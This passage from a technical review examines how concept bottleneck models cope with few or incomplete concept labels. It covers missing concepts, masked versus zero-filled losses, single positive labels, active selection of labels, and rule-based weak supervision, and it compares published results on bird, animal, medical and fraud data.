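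CSS also used more labels than VH-CBM. It used 1,800 images, nine per bird species, each labelled for 312 attributes. That makes 561,600 labels, compared with 38,080 for VH-CBM. On AwA2, all images of a class share the same concept labels, so nine of the ten labelled images per class add no new concept information.

WBCAtt is a stricter test because its labels vary within each cell type. CSS used half the attribute labels to correct the scores of PLIP, a VLM for pathology, which raised accuracy from 42.6% to 64.2%. A model that predicted the attributes directly from PLIP's image features reached 66.1%, and CSS beat it only when labels were scarcer. As with class names, text helps most when there are few labelled images.

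The corrected scores can also be used to train a model that doesn't need CLIP. A ResNet18 trained on the concept scores from CSS reached 63.2% concept accuracy on CUB, almost the same as CSS itself, while one trained on CLIP's original scores reached 18.8%.

### Where the embeddings fall short

No probe or GP can recover a concept that the encoder does not represent. If two lesions differ only in a fine pigment pattern and their embeddings are nearly identical, a label for one will spread to the other, whether or not the label is correct there.

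Debole and colleagues included Derma as a hard case because CLIP and DINO embeddings separate skin lesions poorly. VH-CBM's concept F1 there was only 0.67, but the fully labelled CBM did no better. The AUC of 0.92 with DINO suggests that the embeddings contain useful information about the lesion types. The low F1 may be partly due to rare types, since a type making up 1% of the images would appear only three or four times among 340. The VLM's phrases were almost useless on this dataset, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57.

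Frozen features can do much worse in other medical applications. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) compared several ways of adapting a pretrained model, and linear probing had the lowest AUC, at 0.595. The other strategies can change the features, which helps when medical images differ greatly from the encoder's training images.

*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (Ma and Gilhuijs, 2026) tested concepts that radiologists use to describe tumours, such as the shape and margin of a mass. A CBM on a pretrained backbone, trained with concept labels for 10% of patients (roughly a hundred images), had concept AUCs of 0.62 for breast masses, 0.65 for breast calcifications and 0.60 for lung nodules. VLMs trained on mammograms or chest scans had AUCs of about 0.50, no better than chance.

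Ma and Gilhuijs improved on this by adding knowledge about how often each sign occurs in benign and malignant cases. For example, if 60% of malignant masses have a spiky margin, the model's average prediction for the unlabelled malignant masses in a batch should be close to 0.6. Unlike a class-level label, this allows individual cases to differ. They also used this knowledge to set the initial weights of the label predictor, which mattered more. With 10% of patients labelled, the AUCs rose to 0.74, 0.79 and 0.64.

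However, these frequencies came from the concept labels of all the training patients, so the 10% understates the labelling involved. Ma and Gilhuijs also tried rough frequencies based on general radiological knowledge, which need no extra labels. Averaged over runs with 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of patients labelled, the AUC for masses was 0.59 for the ordinary CBM, 0.68 with the rough frequencies and 0.72 with the exact ones. For lung nodules, the rough frequencies worked as well as the exact ones, but both gave an AUC of only 0.63.

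## What happens when only some concepts are labelled?

VH-CBM and its competitors learned from a few images labelled for every concept. An annotator with limited time could instead label many images for only some of the concepts. The label table is then missing whole columns if nobody labels a concept, or individual cells if annotators label a concept in only some of the images. Missing columns limit what the bottleneck can express, while the harm from missing cells depends mostly on how the training loss handles them.

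### Missing columns

Suppose "black back" were the only concept in the toy example. Crows and magpies both have black backs, so a label predictor that receives only this concept can only guess between them. Two early experiments measured the effect on real data by training models on random subsets of the concepts.

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on subsets of the 112 CUB concepts. With 28 concepts, a CEM identified the species of 76.8% of the birds, almost as many as with all 112 (77.1%). CBMs with a single score per concept lost clearly more accuracy when trained on fewer concepts. The team then fitted linear probes to the vectors of the 28-concept CEM, and these predicted the other 84 concepts correctly 94.3% of the time. The probes don't save any labels, because training them requires labels for all 84 concepts. Their accuracy also doesn't mean that the CEM had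 learned to detect those concepts, because the lookup shortcut would be right about 96% of the time at this species accuracy, if wrong species lists again differ from the right ones in 20 concepts.

*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) used all 312 CUB attributes, so a tenth of them is about 31 concepts. Each cell of the table gives task accuracy, then concept accuracy, in per cent. An ordinary network without concepts reached 82.3% task accuracy.

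| Model | 10% of concepts | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, parts trained independently | 33.6 / 94.2 | 62.0 / 95.3 | 74.7 / 96.7 | 76.0 / 96.6 |
| CBM, parts trained in sequence | 45.5 / 94.2 | 62.0 / 95.3 | 74.3 / 96.7 | 76.3 / 96.6 |
| CBM, parts trained jointly | 75.2 / 90.7 | 78.5 / 92.0 | 79.6 / 93.5 | 80.1 / 93.2 |
| CEM | 76.1 / 93.6 | 79.3 / 93.9 | 79.5 / 94.1 | 82.5 / 94.8 |
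| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 82.4 / 96.6 | 83.2 / 96.8 | 83.9 / 97.1 | 84.1 / 97.3 |

With a tenth of the concepts, the independently trained CBM loses more than half of its task accuracy, while the jointly trained one loses only 5 points. But the joint model predicts the same 31 concepts less accurately than the other two CBMs do. Its concept accuracy is 90.7%, about what a model would get on the 312 attributes by always predicting "absent". Its small loss in task accuracy therefore doesn't show that joint training makes most concept labels unnecessary.

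The independent model is a slightly unfair comparison, because its label predictor is trained on concept labels of 0 and 1 but receives uncertain predictions at test time. Sequential training avoids this mismatch and reaches 45.5%. Most of the remaining 30-point gap must come from leakage, which is species information in the scores that the 31 named concepts don't express. Someone who reads the scores as concepts therefore cannot see why the model gets those additional birds right.

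The same pattern appears on AwA2. With 8 or 9 of the 85 attributes, task accuracy falls from 94.9% to 42.4% for the independent CBM, but only from 95.4% to 89.2% for the joint one.

The joint CBMs of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues were less robust to missing concepts than those of Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, probably because their concept loss had a weight of 5 instead of 0.01. The lower weight gives the task loss far more influence over the scores.

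Coop-CBM, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's own method, encourages the transfer of species information by training the layer just before the concept scores to also predict the species directly. The orthogonal loss makes the features of two images similar if they share a concept label and dissimilar if they don't. With 31 concepts, Coop-CBM with this loss matches the ordinary network and has the highest concept accuracy in its column. However, high scores on both measures don't rule out the lookup shortcut on CUB.

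Labelling a random subset of the attributes also doesn't reduce the work in proportion. A random tenth of CUB's 312 attributes still involves about two thirds of the 28 questions that its workers answered. Recent studies more often drop whole questions. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, for example, uses a version of CUB with 22 concepts from 7 questions, such as bill shape and breast colour, so workers would need to answer only a quarter of the questions. Its reduced version of AwA2 keeps 9 attributes, including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce".

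Shorter concept lists also change the explanations. *CI-CBM* (2026), which studies models that learn new classes in stages, randomly removed half of the concepts. In the examples it examined, the explanations shifted from the missing details to related concepts that were still visible in the image. An explanation for a magpie might still mention its black back but no longer its long tail. It would be accurate but omit the feature that separates magpies from crows.

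### Adding concepts without names

If the concept list is too short, one can add scores that no human has named or labelled. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, combined a CBM with a self-explaining neural network, which learns its own concepts. Their model, CBM-AUC, puts both kinds of concept into one list c(x) and predicts each class with

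f(x) = θ(x) · c(x)

This is a weighted sum like that of an ordinary label predictor, except that a second network computes the weights θ(x) for each image. "Black back" may count for a lot in one photograph and for little in another, so a reader has to check the weights each time. The training loss has four parts:

loss = L_task + α · L_dis + β · L_θ + λ · Σⱼ L_concept,ⱼ

Only the last part needs concept labels. L_dis trains a small network to tell whether unnamed scores and image features come from the same photograph, which encourages the unnamed scores to describe the image. L_θ keeps the weights stable when the concepts change slightly. For CUB, the model also sets half of the unnamed scores to zero for each image, so each prediction depends on fewer of them.

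Adding 144 unnamed concepts to all 112 named ones reduced the species error on CUB from 19.9% to 17.7%, close to the 17.5% that Koh and colleagues reported for an ordinary network. Adding 16 reduced it to 18.3%. In a test on driving scenes with 21 named concepts, such as "traffic light is green", adding 9 unnamed ones raised the average F1 for the car's possible actions from 0.61 to 0.66. The F1 for the named concepts also rose, from 0.29 to 0.34.

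Sawada and Nakamura also tested whether unnamed concepts could replace missing labels. They kept the total at 112 concepts but replaced more and more of the named ones with unnamed ones. Species error hardly changed, while the error of a CBM with only the remaining named concepts rose sharply. They then looked for the score that correlated best with each of the original 112 concepts. These correlations fell about as fast as in the CBM, so the unnamed scores supplied species information but did not correspond to the concepts that had lost their labels. In the driving scenes, one unnamed concept responded to traffic signs, signals and the cars ahead all at once, which would be hard to name.

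### Corrections with an incomplete list

Unnamed scores can also make interventions less useful. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested hybrid CBMs, which add unnamed scores to an ordinary CBM, and found that correcting the named concepts had little effect on the predicted species. The label predictor can base its prediction on the unnamed scores, which the correction doesn't change.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, returned to this problem with the 22-concept version of CUB. Several kinds of model hardly improved when a simulated user corrected their concepts, including hybrid CBMs with many unnamed scores and some jointly trained CBMs. The same kinds of model did improve when they had all 112 concepts, although some of them only slightly. The remedy is an additional loss:

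L_int = L_task(f(g(x | c)), y)

Here g(x | c) is the bottleneck with every named concept set to its true value, so the model is trained to predict the species from corrected concepts. Suppose "black back" is the only named concept, and there is one unnamed score. For a magpie, L_int sets "black back" to 1, which rules out a robin but not a crow. The unnamed score then only has to separate the magpie from the crow, so training encourages the label predictor to use both. CEM training normally has a similar effect because it randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values. Without these replacements, the CEM was among the models that stopped responding to corrections.

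With this loss, a hybrid CBM with 22 named and 500 unnamed scores identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM with the same 22 concepts. Their concept AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.937 and 0.939. Corrections also improved the hybrid model's accuracy. After several, it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected, because even perfect answers to seven questions don't separate all 200 species.

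So a project can label a quarter of the concepts and keep both its task accuracy and useful interventions. But the hybrid model's 26-point lead comes from 500 scores that nobody can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a CBM without those scores could not explain more, because it has the same 22 concepts and is less accurate. That is a fair argument for someone who only needs predictions, but anyone who needs to know the reasons for each prediction may prefer the less accurate model, or more concept labels.

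Extra capacity does not always help, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) used a synthetic task about robots in which the concept list lacked one relevant concept, the shape of the feet. It tested three models that pass additional image information to the label predictor. Even when the listed concepts were corrected perfectly, none of the models did better than an ordinary network. The CEM's vectors contained the foot shape, but its label predictor made little use of it.

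### Missing cells and the masked loss

When only some cells are missing, the training loss has to distinguish "absent" from "not asked". The correct treatment follows from the probability that the model assigns to the labels it has. Let pⱼ be the predicted probability that concept j is present. A missing label could be 1 or 0, so we add up the two possibilities:

P(known labels | x) = Π_asked P(cⱼ | x) · Π_not asked (pⱼ + (1 − pⱼ))

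Every factor in the second product equals 1, so the missing cells drop out. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the known labels gives the masked loss:

L_masked = Σⱼ mⱼ · BCE(pⱼ, cⱼ) / Σⱼ mⱼ

The mask mⱼ is 1 if someone judged concept j in this image and 0 otherwise. The derivation assumes that the concepts are independent given the image and that whether someone asked about a concept does not depend on the answer.

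The common alternative is to replace missing labels with zeros. The table shows the difference for a magpie with five concepts, two of which an annotator labelled.

| | Black back | White belly | Long tail | Red crown | Webbed feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label | 1 | · | · | 0 | · |
| Prediction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss with gaps masked | 0.11 | none | none | 0.11 | none |
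| Loss with gaps set to 0 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

All five predictions are on the correct side of 0.5, but setting the missing labels to zero raises the total loss from 0.21 to 2.84. The white belly and the long tail, which the model recognised correctly, account for 89% of the 2.84. The penalty is largest where the model is most confident, and training reduces the loss by making the model less confident about white bellies.

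Suppose annotators judge a random share r of the cells, and a concept is present with probability q in images of a certain kind. After zero-filling, a share r · q of these images has the label "present", and the model minimizes its loss by predicting r · q. If annotators judged a tenth of the cells, the model would learn to give a plainly visible white belly a probability of 0.1, and with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it would never report one. Zero-filling doesn't change how the model ranks the images, however, so AUC could be excellent while F1 is zero. Dividing the predictions by r would correct them, but only if annotators skipped cells at random.

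Zero-filling is easier to defend when the labeller has considered every concept on the list, as in SkinCon, than when nobody has assessed the concepts, as with some of the knee x-rays.

Sparse tables are also a practical way to organise labelling. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) names features that a trained network already uses, then collects about 1,000 labelled images per concept, so an image may have labels for several concepts or for none. The images for each concept include some that activate the feature and some that don't, and they are spread across the classes so that the concept doesn't become a proxy for a class. This selection depends on the image but not on the annotator's answer, so it is compatible with the masked loss.

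### Masking against zeros on ImageNet

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two treatments on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A language model proposed concepts for each class, 4,751 in total. An object detector then searched each training image only for the concepts of that image's class. The same procedure kept about 17 concepts per class on a smaller dataset, so the detector probably left more than 99% of the cells in ImageNet unexamined.

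Shi and colleagues trained one model with zeros in these cells and another with a masked loss, keeping all other settings the same. The second column of results shows the accuracy after they removed, for each image, the scores of all concepts that the detector had not searched for.

| Treatment of missing cells | Task accuracy (%) | After removing unsearched concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 81.91 | 86.46 |
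| Masked | 81.44 | 80.86 |

The choice changes task accuracy by only 0.47 points but has a large effect on the concept scores. The masked model gave an average of 106 more unsearched concepts per image a score above 0.5.

The removal test is only a diagnostic, because it requires knowing which concepts the detector searched for. Those concepts depend on the true class, so the test reveals part of the answer to the model. This hint improves the zero-filled model by 4.6 points. The masked model does slightly worse despite the hint, and 31% of its predictions change, so it must rely considerably on the unsearched concepts.

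Zero-filling probably does so little harm to task accuracy because the false zeros depend on the class. If the concept list for magpies includes "long tail" and the list for pheasants does not, every pheasant is labelled zero for "long tail" despite having one. Training then makes the "long tail" score track something closer to "magpie", which helps identify the species but misdescribes the bird. This is a version of the lookup shortcut, and it would not show up in task accuracy.

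The 106 additional concepts are not necessarily correct. The masked loss gives the model no concept labels for those cells, so the task loss can influence their scores freely. Shi and colleagues therefore had people check 453 image-concept pairs from 151 images. Of the sampled high-scoring concepts that the detector had not searched for, 72.9% were in the picture, compared with 90.7% of the concepts it had found. The check cannot measure how many visible concepts the model missed. Shi and colleagues recommend masking when labels are incomplete, but they used zeros for their own main results.

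### When all the labels are positive

Masking fails if annotators record only what they see. Someone who tags a photograph with "black back" and "long tail" provides two positive labels and no negative ones. The masked loss is then

L = −(ln p_black back + ln p_long tail) / 2

and a model can reduce it to zero by answering "present" for every concept in every image. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, a 2021 paper on tagging photographs, points out this problem and describes the usual solution, which is to assume that every unobserved label is negative. With L concepts and an observed label zⱼ, the loss becomes

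L_AN = −(1/L) · Σⱼ ( [zⱼ = 1] · ln pⱼ + [zⱼ ≠ 1] · ln(1 − pⱼ) )

where each square bracket is 1 if the condition in it is true and 0 otherwise. This prevents the model from always answering "present", but at the price of false negatives.

The extreme case is a single positive label per image. About 22 of the 112 concepts are present in a typical CUB image. If an annotator names one of them at random and the rest are assumed absent, 21 of the 111 assumed negatives are wrong. A concept that is clearly present is labelled "present" one time in 22, so the model learns to give it a probability of about 0.05. One remedy is to give the assumed negatives less weight. A weight of 1/21 would raise that probability to 0.5, but choosing this weight requires knowing roughly how many concepts an image contains.

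*Hyperbolic Structured Classification for Robust Single Positive Multi-label Learning* (2025) lists several other remedies, including estimating the missing labels during training and taking additional positive labels from CLIP. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Acknowledging the Unknown for Multi-label Learning with Single Positive Labels*, instead treat the missing labels as unknown. Their loss rewards the model for being uncertain about them, by maximising the entropy

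H(p) = −p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5. This has a much gentler effect on confident predictions than assuming a negative. Suppose the model gives an unlabelled white belly a probability of 0.99. The slope of the loss with respect to the score before the logistic function is 0.99 for an assumed negative, but only about 0.05 for the entropy term. What the model has learned from labelled white bellies can therefore survive. Zhou and colleagues then add pseudo-labels, with different rules for positive and negative ones.

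These methods come from research on tagging photographs, where the labels are usually objects, and their results may not carry over to the finer attributes of a CBM. Many of the experiments also keep one positive label per image at random, which real annotators would not do. *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (2026) uses a more realistic setup, in which each image keeps its most salient label. A birdwatcher describing a magpie would probably mention the long tail but rarely the length of the bill. With only such labels, "long tail" might have thousands of positive examples and "medium-length bill" almost none, and no single weight for the assumed negatives could correct both. Even a few "no" answers from an annotator provide negative labels that would otherwise have to be assumed.

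## Which labels are worth asking for?

People who tag whatever they notice leave inconspicuous concepts almost unlabelled. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which labels people provide. It trains a model on the labels available so far, scores each missing label by its likely usefulness, sends the highest-scoring ones to an annotator, and retrains. In ordinary classification each example has one label, so the only choice is which examples to send. A CBM needs many labels per example, so one also has to decide how to group them.

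### Rows, columns or cells

In the label table, one can buy a row (an image with all its concepts), a column (one concept across many images) or a single cell. Single cells give the algorithm the most freedom, but they can waste the annotator's time. Suppose an annotator needs a seconds to open and understand an image and b seconds for each judgement. Then n labels for one image take

time = a + b · n

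For a medical scan with 20 concepts, the fixed time per image, a, might be 60 seconds and the time per label, b, 5 seconds. Labelling the whole row takes 160 seconds, or 8 per label, while labelling a single cell takes 65, so a cell has to be about eight times as useful as an average one to be worth requesting alone. For a bird photograph with 28 questions and two seconds for both a and b, it only has to be about twice as useful. The smallest sensible unit to request may also be larger than a cell. In CUB, one answer about belly colour fills 15 cells, so an algorithm that ranks those cells separately would miscalculate the time they take.

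Labeling by column saves time in a different way, because the annotator has to keep only one definition in mind and can compare images side by side. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, the AI model GPT-4.1 labels one concept at a time in a grid of 25 images. Showing it one image at a time raised its agreement with the CUB labels from 69.5% to 74.0%, but would have increased the cost of labeling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

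Some concepts also need more expensive annotators than others. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) notes that a layperson can spot a pacemaker or other support device on a chest x-ray, while some signs require a radiologist. Other concepts may be unnecessary. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pool of unnamed features and repeatedly adds the one that best explains where the bottleneck still differs from an unrestricted model. This method doesn't collect labels, but it leaves only a few dozen concepts to name and check.

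### Scoring a missing label

The most common score is the entropy H(p) from the previous section, where p is the predicted probability that a concept is present. The least certain predictions score highest. To score a whole image, one can add up the entropies of its concepts. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, use a weighted version for models whose concepts depend on each other:

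score(x) = (Σⱼ wⱼ · H(pⱼ)^q)^(1/q)

The weight wⱼ is larger for concepts linked to many others. A larger q brings the score closer to the entropy of the most uncertain concept, which keeps the score from being low when the model is very uncertain about one concept but confident about many others.

Another score is the variance, which for a single yes/no prediction is p · (1 − p) and ranks cells in the same order as entropy. The two rankings can differ when a model predicts a range of possible scores for each concept. For example, a mean score of 5 with a standard deviation of 2 has a larger variance than a mean score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, even though the concept is almost certainly present in the first case and equally likely to be present or absent in the second.

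Neither score takes into account how much a concept matters for the task. Consider the magpie in deep shade again, with the same label predictor as before. Subtracting the crow's score from the magpie's gives

difference = −2 × black back + 4 × white belly + 2 × long tail

We can measure a concept's influence by how much this difference changes when the concept goes from absent to present.

| | Black back | White belly | Long tail |
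|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Entropy | 0.33 | 0.50 | **0.61** |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.16 | **0.21** |
| Influence | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Influence × variance | 0.18 | **0.64** | 0.42 |

Ranking concepts by uncertainty alone puts "long tail" first, while weighting uncertainty by influence puts "white belly" first. Either label would change the wrong answer, "crow", to "magpie", but "white belly" would do so by a wider margin (2.8 instead of 1.0).

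Weighting by influence has two drawbacks. Early in training, the label predictor has learned from poor concept scores, so its weights are unreliable. The rule also neglects concepts that hardly affect the task prediction, even if a doctor wants to read them.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, add the two parts instead of multiplying them:

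score = |change in the task score when concept k is set to a fixed value| + λ · variance

They set λ to 0.1. Because of the addition, an influential concept can come first even if the model is nearly certain about it.

Their preferred rule is expected information gain, which estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model itself. It requires several plausible versions of the model, each with its own prediction pₘ:

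gain = H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ)

Suppose one version gives "white belly" a probability of 0.95 and another gives 0.05. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, but each version alone has an entropy of only 0.20. The gain is 0.49, because a label would show which version is right. If both versions give 0.5, the entropy of the average is the same but the gain is zero. This may happen with a belly that some people call red and others rufous, where another opinion would teach the model little. Entropy can't distinguish these two cases. (Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order. Taken literally, that would select the least informative labels, so it is probably a misprint.)

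### Confident mistakes

All these rules except the one that adds influence give low scores to labels the model predicts with high confidence, so they can miss confident errors. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) examines this problem in models that resemble CBMs but use fixed logical rules as the label predictor. For example, a car has to stop for both pedestrians and red lights. If the model mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, the car still stops, so the task labels never expose the error and the model can become very confident in it.

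The proposed remedy is to train several models that all predict the task labels well but disagree about the concepts, and average their predictions. On a task of adding handwritten digits, this reduced the calibration error of the concepts from 0.69 to 0.37. According to the paper, selecting labels by entropy fails in these models without such a correction. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the field, also concludes that uncertainty-based selection saves labels only if the uncertainty estimates are informative.

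The lookup shortcut on CUB could cause the same problem. A model that has recognised a magpie may predict a long tail with near certainty even when the photograph doesn't show the tail. Entropy would rank this cell last, although its label might reveal that the model isn't using the tail.

### Active against random selection

Debole and colleagues tested uncertainty-based selection in VH-CBM, the Gaussian-process model described earlier. In each round, the random version labels every concept in 60 new images. For CelebA, which has 39 concepts, that makes 2,340 labels. The active version draws 95 random images, which have 3,705 image-concept pairs, and labels the 2,340 pairs the model is most uncertain about. The table shows the final concept F1 of both versions, averaged over three runs, after each has received the same number of labels.

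| Dataset | CLIP, active | CLIP, random | DINO, active | DINO, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Derma | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Active selection was slightly better than random selection on all four datasets with CLIP, but with DINO it was worse on three and tied on one. Averaged over all eight comparisons, the difference is almost zero. Debole and colleagues write in the main text that uncertainty helps find the more useful labels, but in the appendix they call random selection competitive, which fits the table better.

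Active selection improved disentanglement, the degree to which each concept score contains information about only one true concept, in all eight comparisons. The gains were 0.01 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and some were smaller than the variation between runs. Spreading the labels over more images may help separate concepts that often occur together.

The rule's potential benefit was limited because it chose cells only from a random set of images and discarded just 37% of those cells. Debole and colleagues could have made it more selective by drawing more images, but they warn that this increases the risk of drawing uninformative ones. The active version also requires the annotator to open as many as 95 images instead of 60. With the timings assumed for the medical scan, collecting the same number of labels would take up to 14% longer.

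Laguna and colleagues tested active selection on reward models, which score the answers of a language model by how much people would prefer them. Developers use these scores to train the language model. For a prompt x and an answer y, their reward is a weighted sum of ten concepts, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and readability:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ(x) · cₖ(x, y)

The concept weights depend on the prompt x, so correctness can count for more in a factual question than in a request for a poem. The probability that answer y is preferred to answer y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). A concept label records which of the two answers is better on one concept, and each request is for one label, covering a single concept for a single pair of answers.

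The data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers on each of ten concepts. Laguna and colleagues then computed the overall preferences as a weighted sum of these judgements, so the concepts explain the preferences completely by design. In each round, the algorithm selected 320 labels, as many as it would take to label 32 pairs on all ten concepts.

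Over five runs, choosing labels by expected information gain improved concept accuracy fastest. The rule that adds influence and variance came second, while variance alone made little difference. All the rules gave similar accuracy on the overall preferences. Laguna and colleagues show these results only as curves and don't report how many labels any rule saved.

The advantage also depended on the encoder. Active selection helped with embeddings from Llama 2, a language model released before UltraFeedback, but brought little or no improvement with embeddings from the newer Llama 3. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had already been trained on UltraFeedback. Alternatively, better embeddings may make most concepts easy to learn from any labels, so choosing the labels helps less. VH-CBM's small advantage also disappeared with the newer encoder.

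Yu and Zhao report larger gains on eight text classification datasets, with labels from a language model. They gave every method the same budget of language-model tokens. Their method also used tokens on concept labels, so it could label fewer texts. It was 2 to 13 points more accurate than random selection and 0.8 to 2.4 points more accurate than the best competing method. But the competing models learned from task labels alone, so these gaps reflect both selection and concept training. Removing the entropy score lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points, and removing a step that retrains only the most influential concept predictors lowered it by 1.2 to 4.6 points. Yu and Zhao did not test their full model with randomly selected texts, and they report only task accuracy.

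There is only weak evidence that these rules reduce the number of concept labels CBMs need. The only direct comparison with human concept labels found no overall gain in concept F1, and the more favourable result used AI-generated labels and preferences computed from those labels. Until there is better evidence, fully labelling randomly chosen images is a sensible default for common concepts.

### Finding rare concepts

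The case for choosing which images to label is stronger when a concept is rare, because a random sample will contain few positive examples. Even a crude way of finding likely positives can turn up more of them.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses features inside a trained classifier for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the classifier's internal activity into many separate features, gives each image an activation for each feature. After GPT-4.1 has proposed a name for a feature, such as "rufous crown", the images to label are chosen as follows:

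1. Take up to 500 images that activate the feature, preferring the strongest activations.
2. Add an equal number of images that don't activate it. Half of these are random, and half are the ones most similar to the activating images.
3. Spread both groups across the classes.
4. Mix activating and non-activating images in grids of 25, and have GPT-4.1 judge each image, with the 25 strongest activations as a reference.

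The similar images in step 2 serve as hard negatives, which are images that lack the concept but that a model could easily mistake for positives. For "rufous crown", they might show birds with brown crowns or rufous backs. A model could separate most random negatives from the positives by overall colour alone. Some of the similar images may turn out to have the concept, since the activation only determines which images to label.

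Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of all images but in 60% of the 500 activating images. The sample then contains at least 300 positives, and finding 300 by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 images. On ImageNet, the procedure labelled about 1,000 images for each of 2,648 concepts, which is less than a thousandth of all image-concept pairs.

The method can only search for concepts that the classifier already represents. Someone with an expert's fixed list of concepts would need another way to find candidates, such as scores from a vision-language model. Selecting the strongest activations also favours typical examples, so a faint or partly hidden crown may rarely appear among the positives.

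The sample also contains a much larger share of positives than the full dataset, which inflates the predicted probabilities. If half of the labelled images are positive but only 1% of all images are, a prediction of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the sample. In the full dataset, the odds are 99 times lower, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. This assumes that the positives and negatives in the sample are otherwise typical. The correction is simple if you know how common the concept is, and labelling a few hundred random images can give a rough estimate.

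The resulting model had an average concept AUC of 0.90 on CUB. The paper includes no version trained on randomly selected images, so it is unclear how much the selection helped. The AUC could also be different on ordinary photographs, because the test labels came from the same selection procedure.

Studies outside CBMs give some support for searching for positives. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), a study of teaching concepts to robots, found that active selection helped more when positives were harder to find. Generating new questions from positives already found also helped, especially when there were few labels. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (2026) examines searches for rare categories in which a user labels only ten images per round. It mainly measures how much of the category's variety the search finds, because near-duplicates would also raise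 a count of positives.

People can also search for useful examples to label themselves. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that arranges image patches by similarity and shows the model's confidence for each. Users looked particularly for patches that the model had classified confidently but wrongly, which selecting by entropy misses. On both concepts tested, models trained on 16 patches chosen by users beat one trained on 44 patches that an algorithm had chosen for their uncertainty. However, the users also marked where the concept appeared in each patch, and the label count doesn't include the time they spent browsing.

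### Questions at test time

Interventions also involve choosing concepts, but for a different purpose. When a birdwatcher corrects "white belly" at test time, the correction improves the prediction for that one photograph without changing the model. A training label changes the concept predictor, so its value depends on how much it improves predictions for other images.

Chauhan and colleagues designed a rule for the test-time problem. After each answer, their system requests the concept with the highest value of

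score = α · entropy + β · influence − γ · cost

They choose the three weights on a validation set. The influence is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted class:

influence = |E[P(class | concept answered)] − P(class | current predictions)|

For the magpie in shade, the model gives "crow" a probability of 0.60. Confirming a white belly would lower it to 0.06, and ruling one out would raise it to 0.77. The model's probability for a white belly is only 0.20, so the expected probability of "crow" is 0.63 and the influence is 0.03. The two possible changes nearly cancel because the absolute value is taken after averaging. "White belly" still has a higher influence than the other two concepts.

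Chauhan and colleagues report gains of 5–10% over competing methods on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays, with five questions per image. These gains don't reduce the number of labels needed for training, because their models had already learned from fully labelled data. A good question at test time can be a poor choice for training. If a bird's belly is hidden behind a branch, someone who saw the bird can identify the species by describing the belly, but a training label for the belly in that photograph would teach the model to predict the belly's appearance from the branch.

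## Can rules and AI models supply the labels?

A company may already have rules that its staff wrote for another purpose, and these can supply concept labels. A general AI model can also supply them by answering questions about images it has never seen before. Researchers call training on such imperfect labels weak supervision. Once the rules or the model are in place, another million labels take little human effort, so the main question is how often the labels are wrong.

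### Fraud rules as labels

Payment companies screen transactions with hand-written rules and record which rules each transaction triggered. Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-Task Learning for Concept-Based Explainability*, turned such a record into concept labels. They linked each rule to one or more of 14 concepts, and fraud experts checked the links. For example, a rule for customers who tried several cards in the past week gives a transaction the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". The manual work grows with the number of rules rather than the number of transactions, so the team could label about 4.8 million transactions at once. However, if no rule covers a suspicious pattern, the labels treat the concept as absent.

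Experts had also labelled about 1,300 transactions by hand, and 842 of these were available for training. Belém and colleagues compared networks trained on these with networks trained on the millions of rule-based labels. They measured mean average precision, which is high when present concepts get higher scores than absent ones. The best networks trained on expert labels exceeded 0.5, while those trained on rule-based labels reached only 0.2 to 0.3. The expert and rule-based labels also overlapped little on the same transactions.

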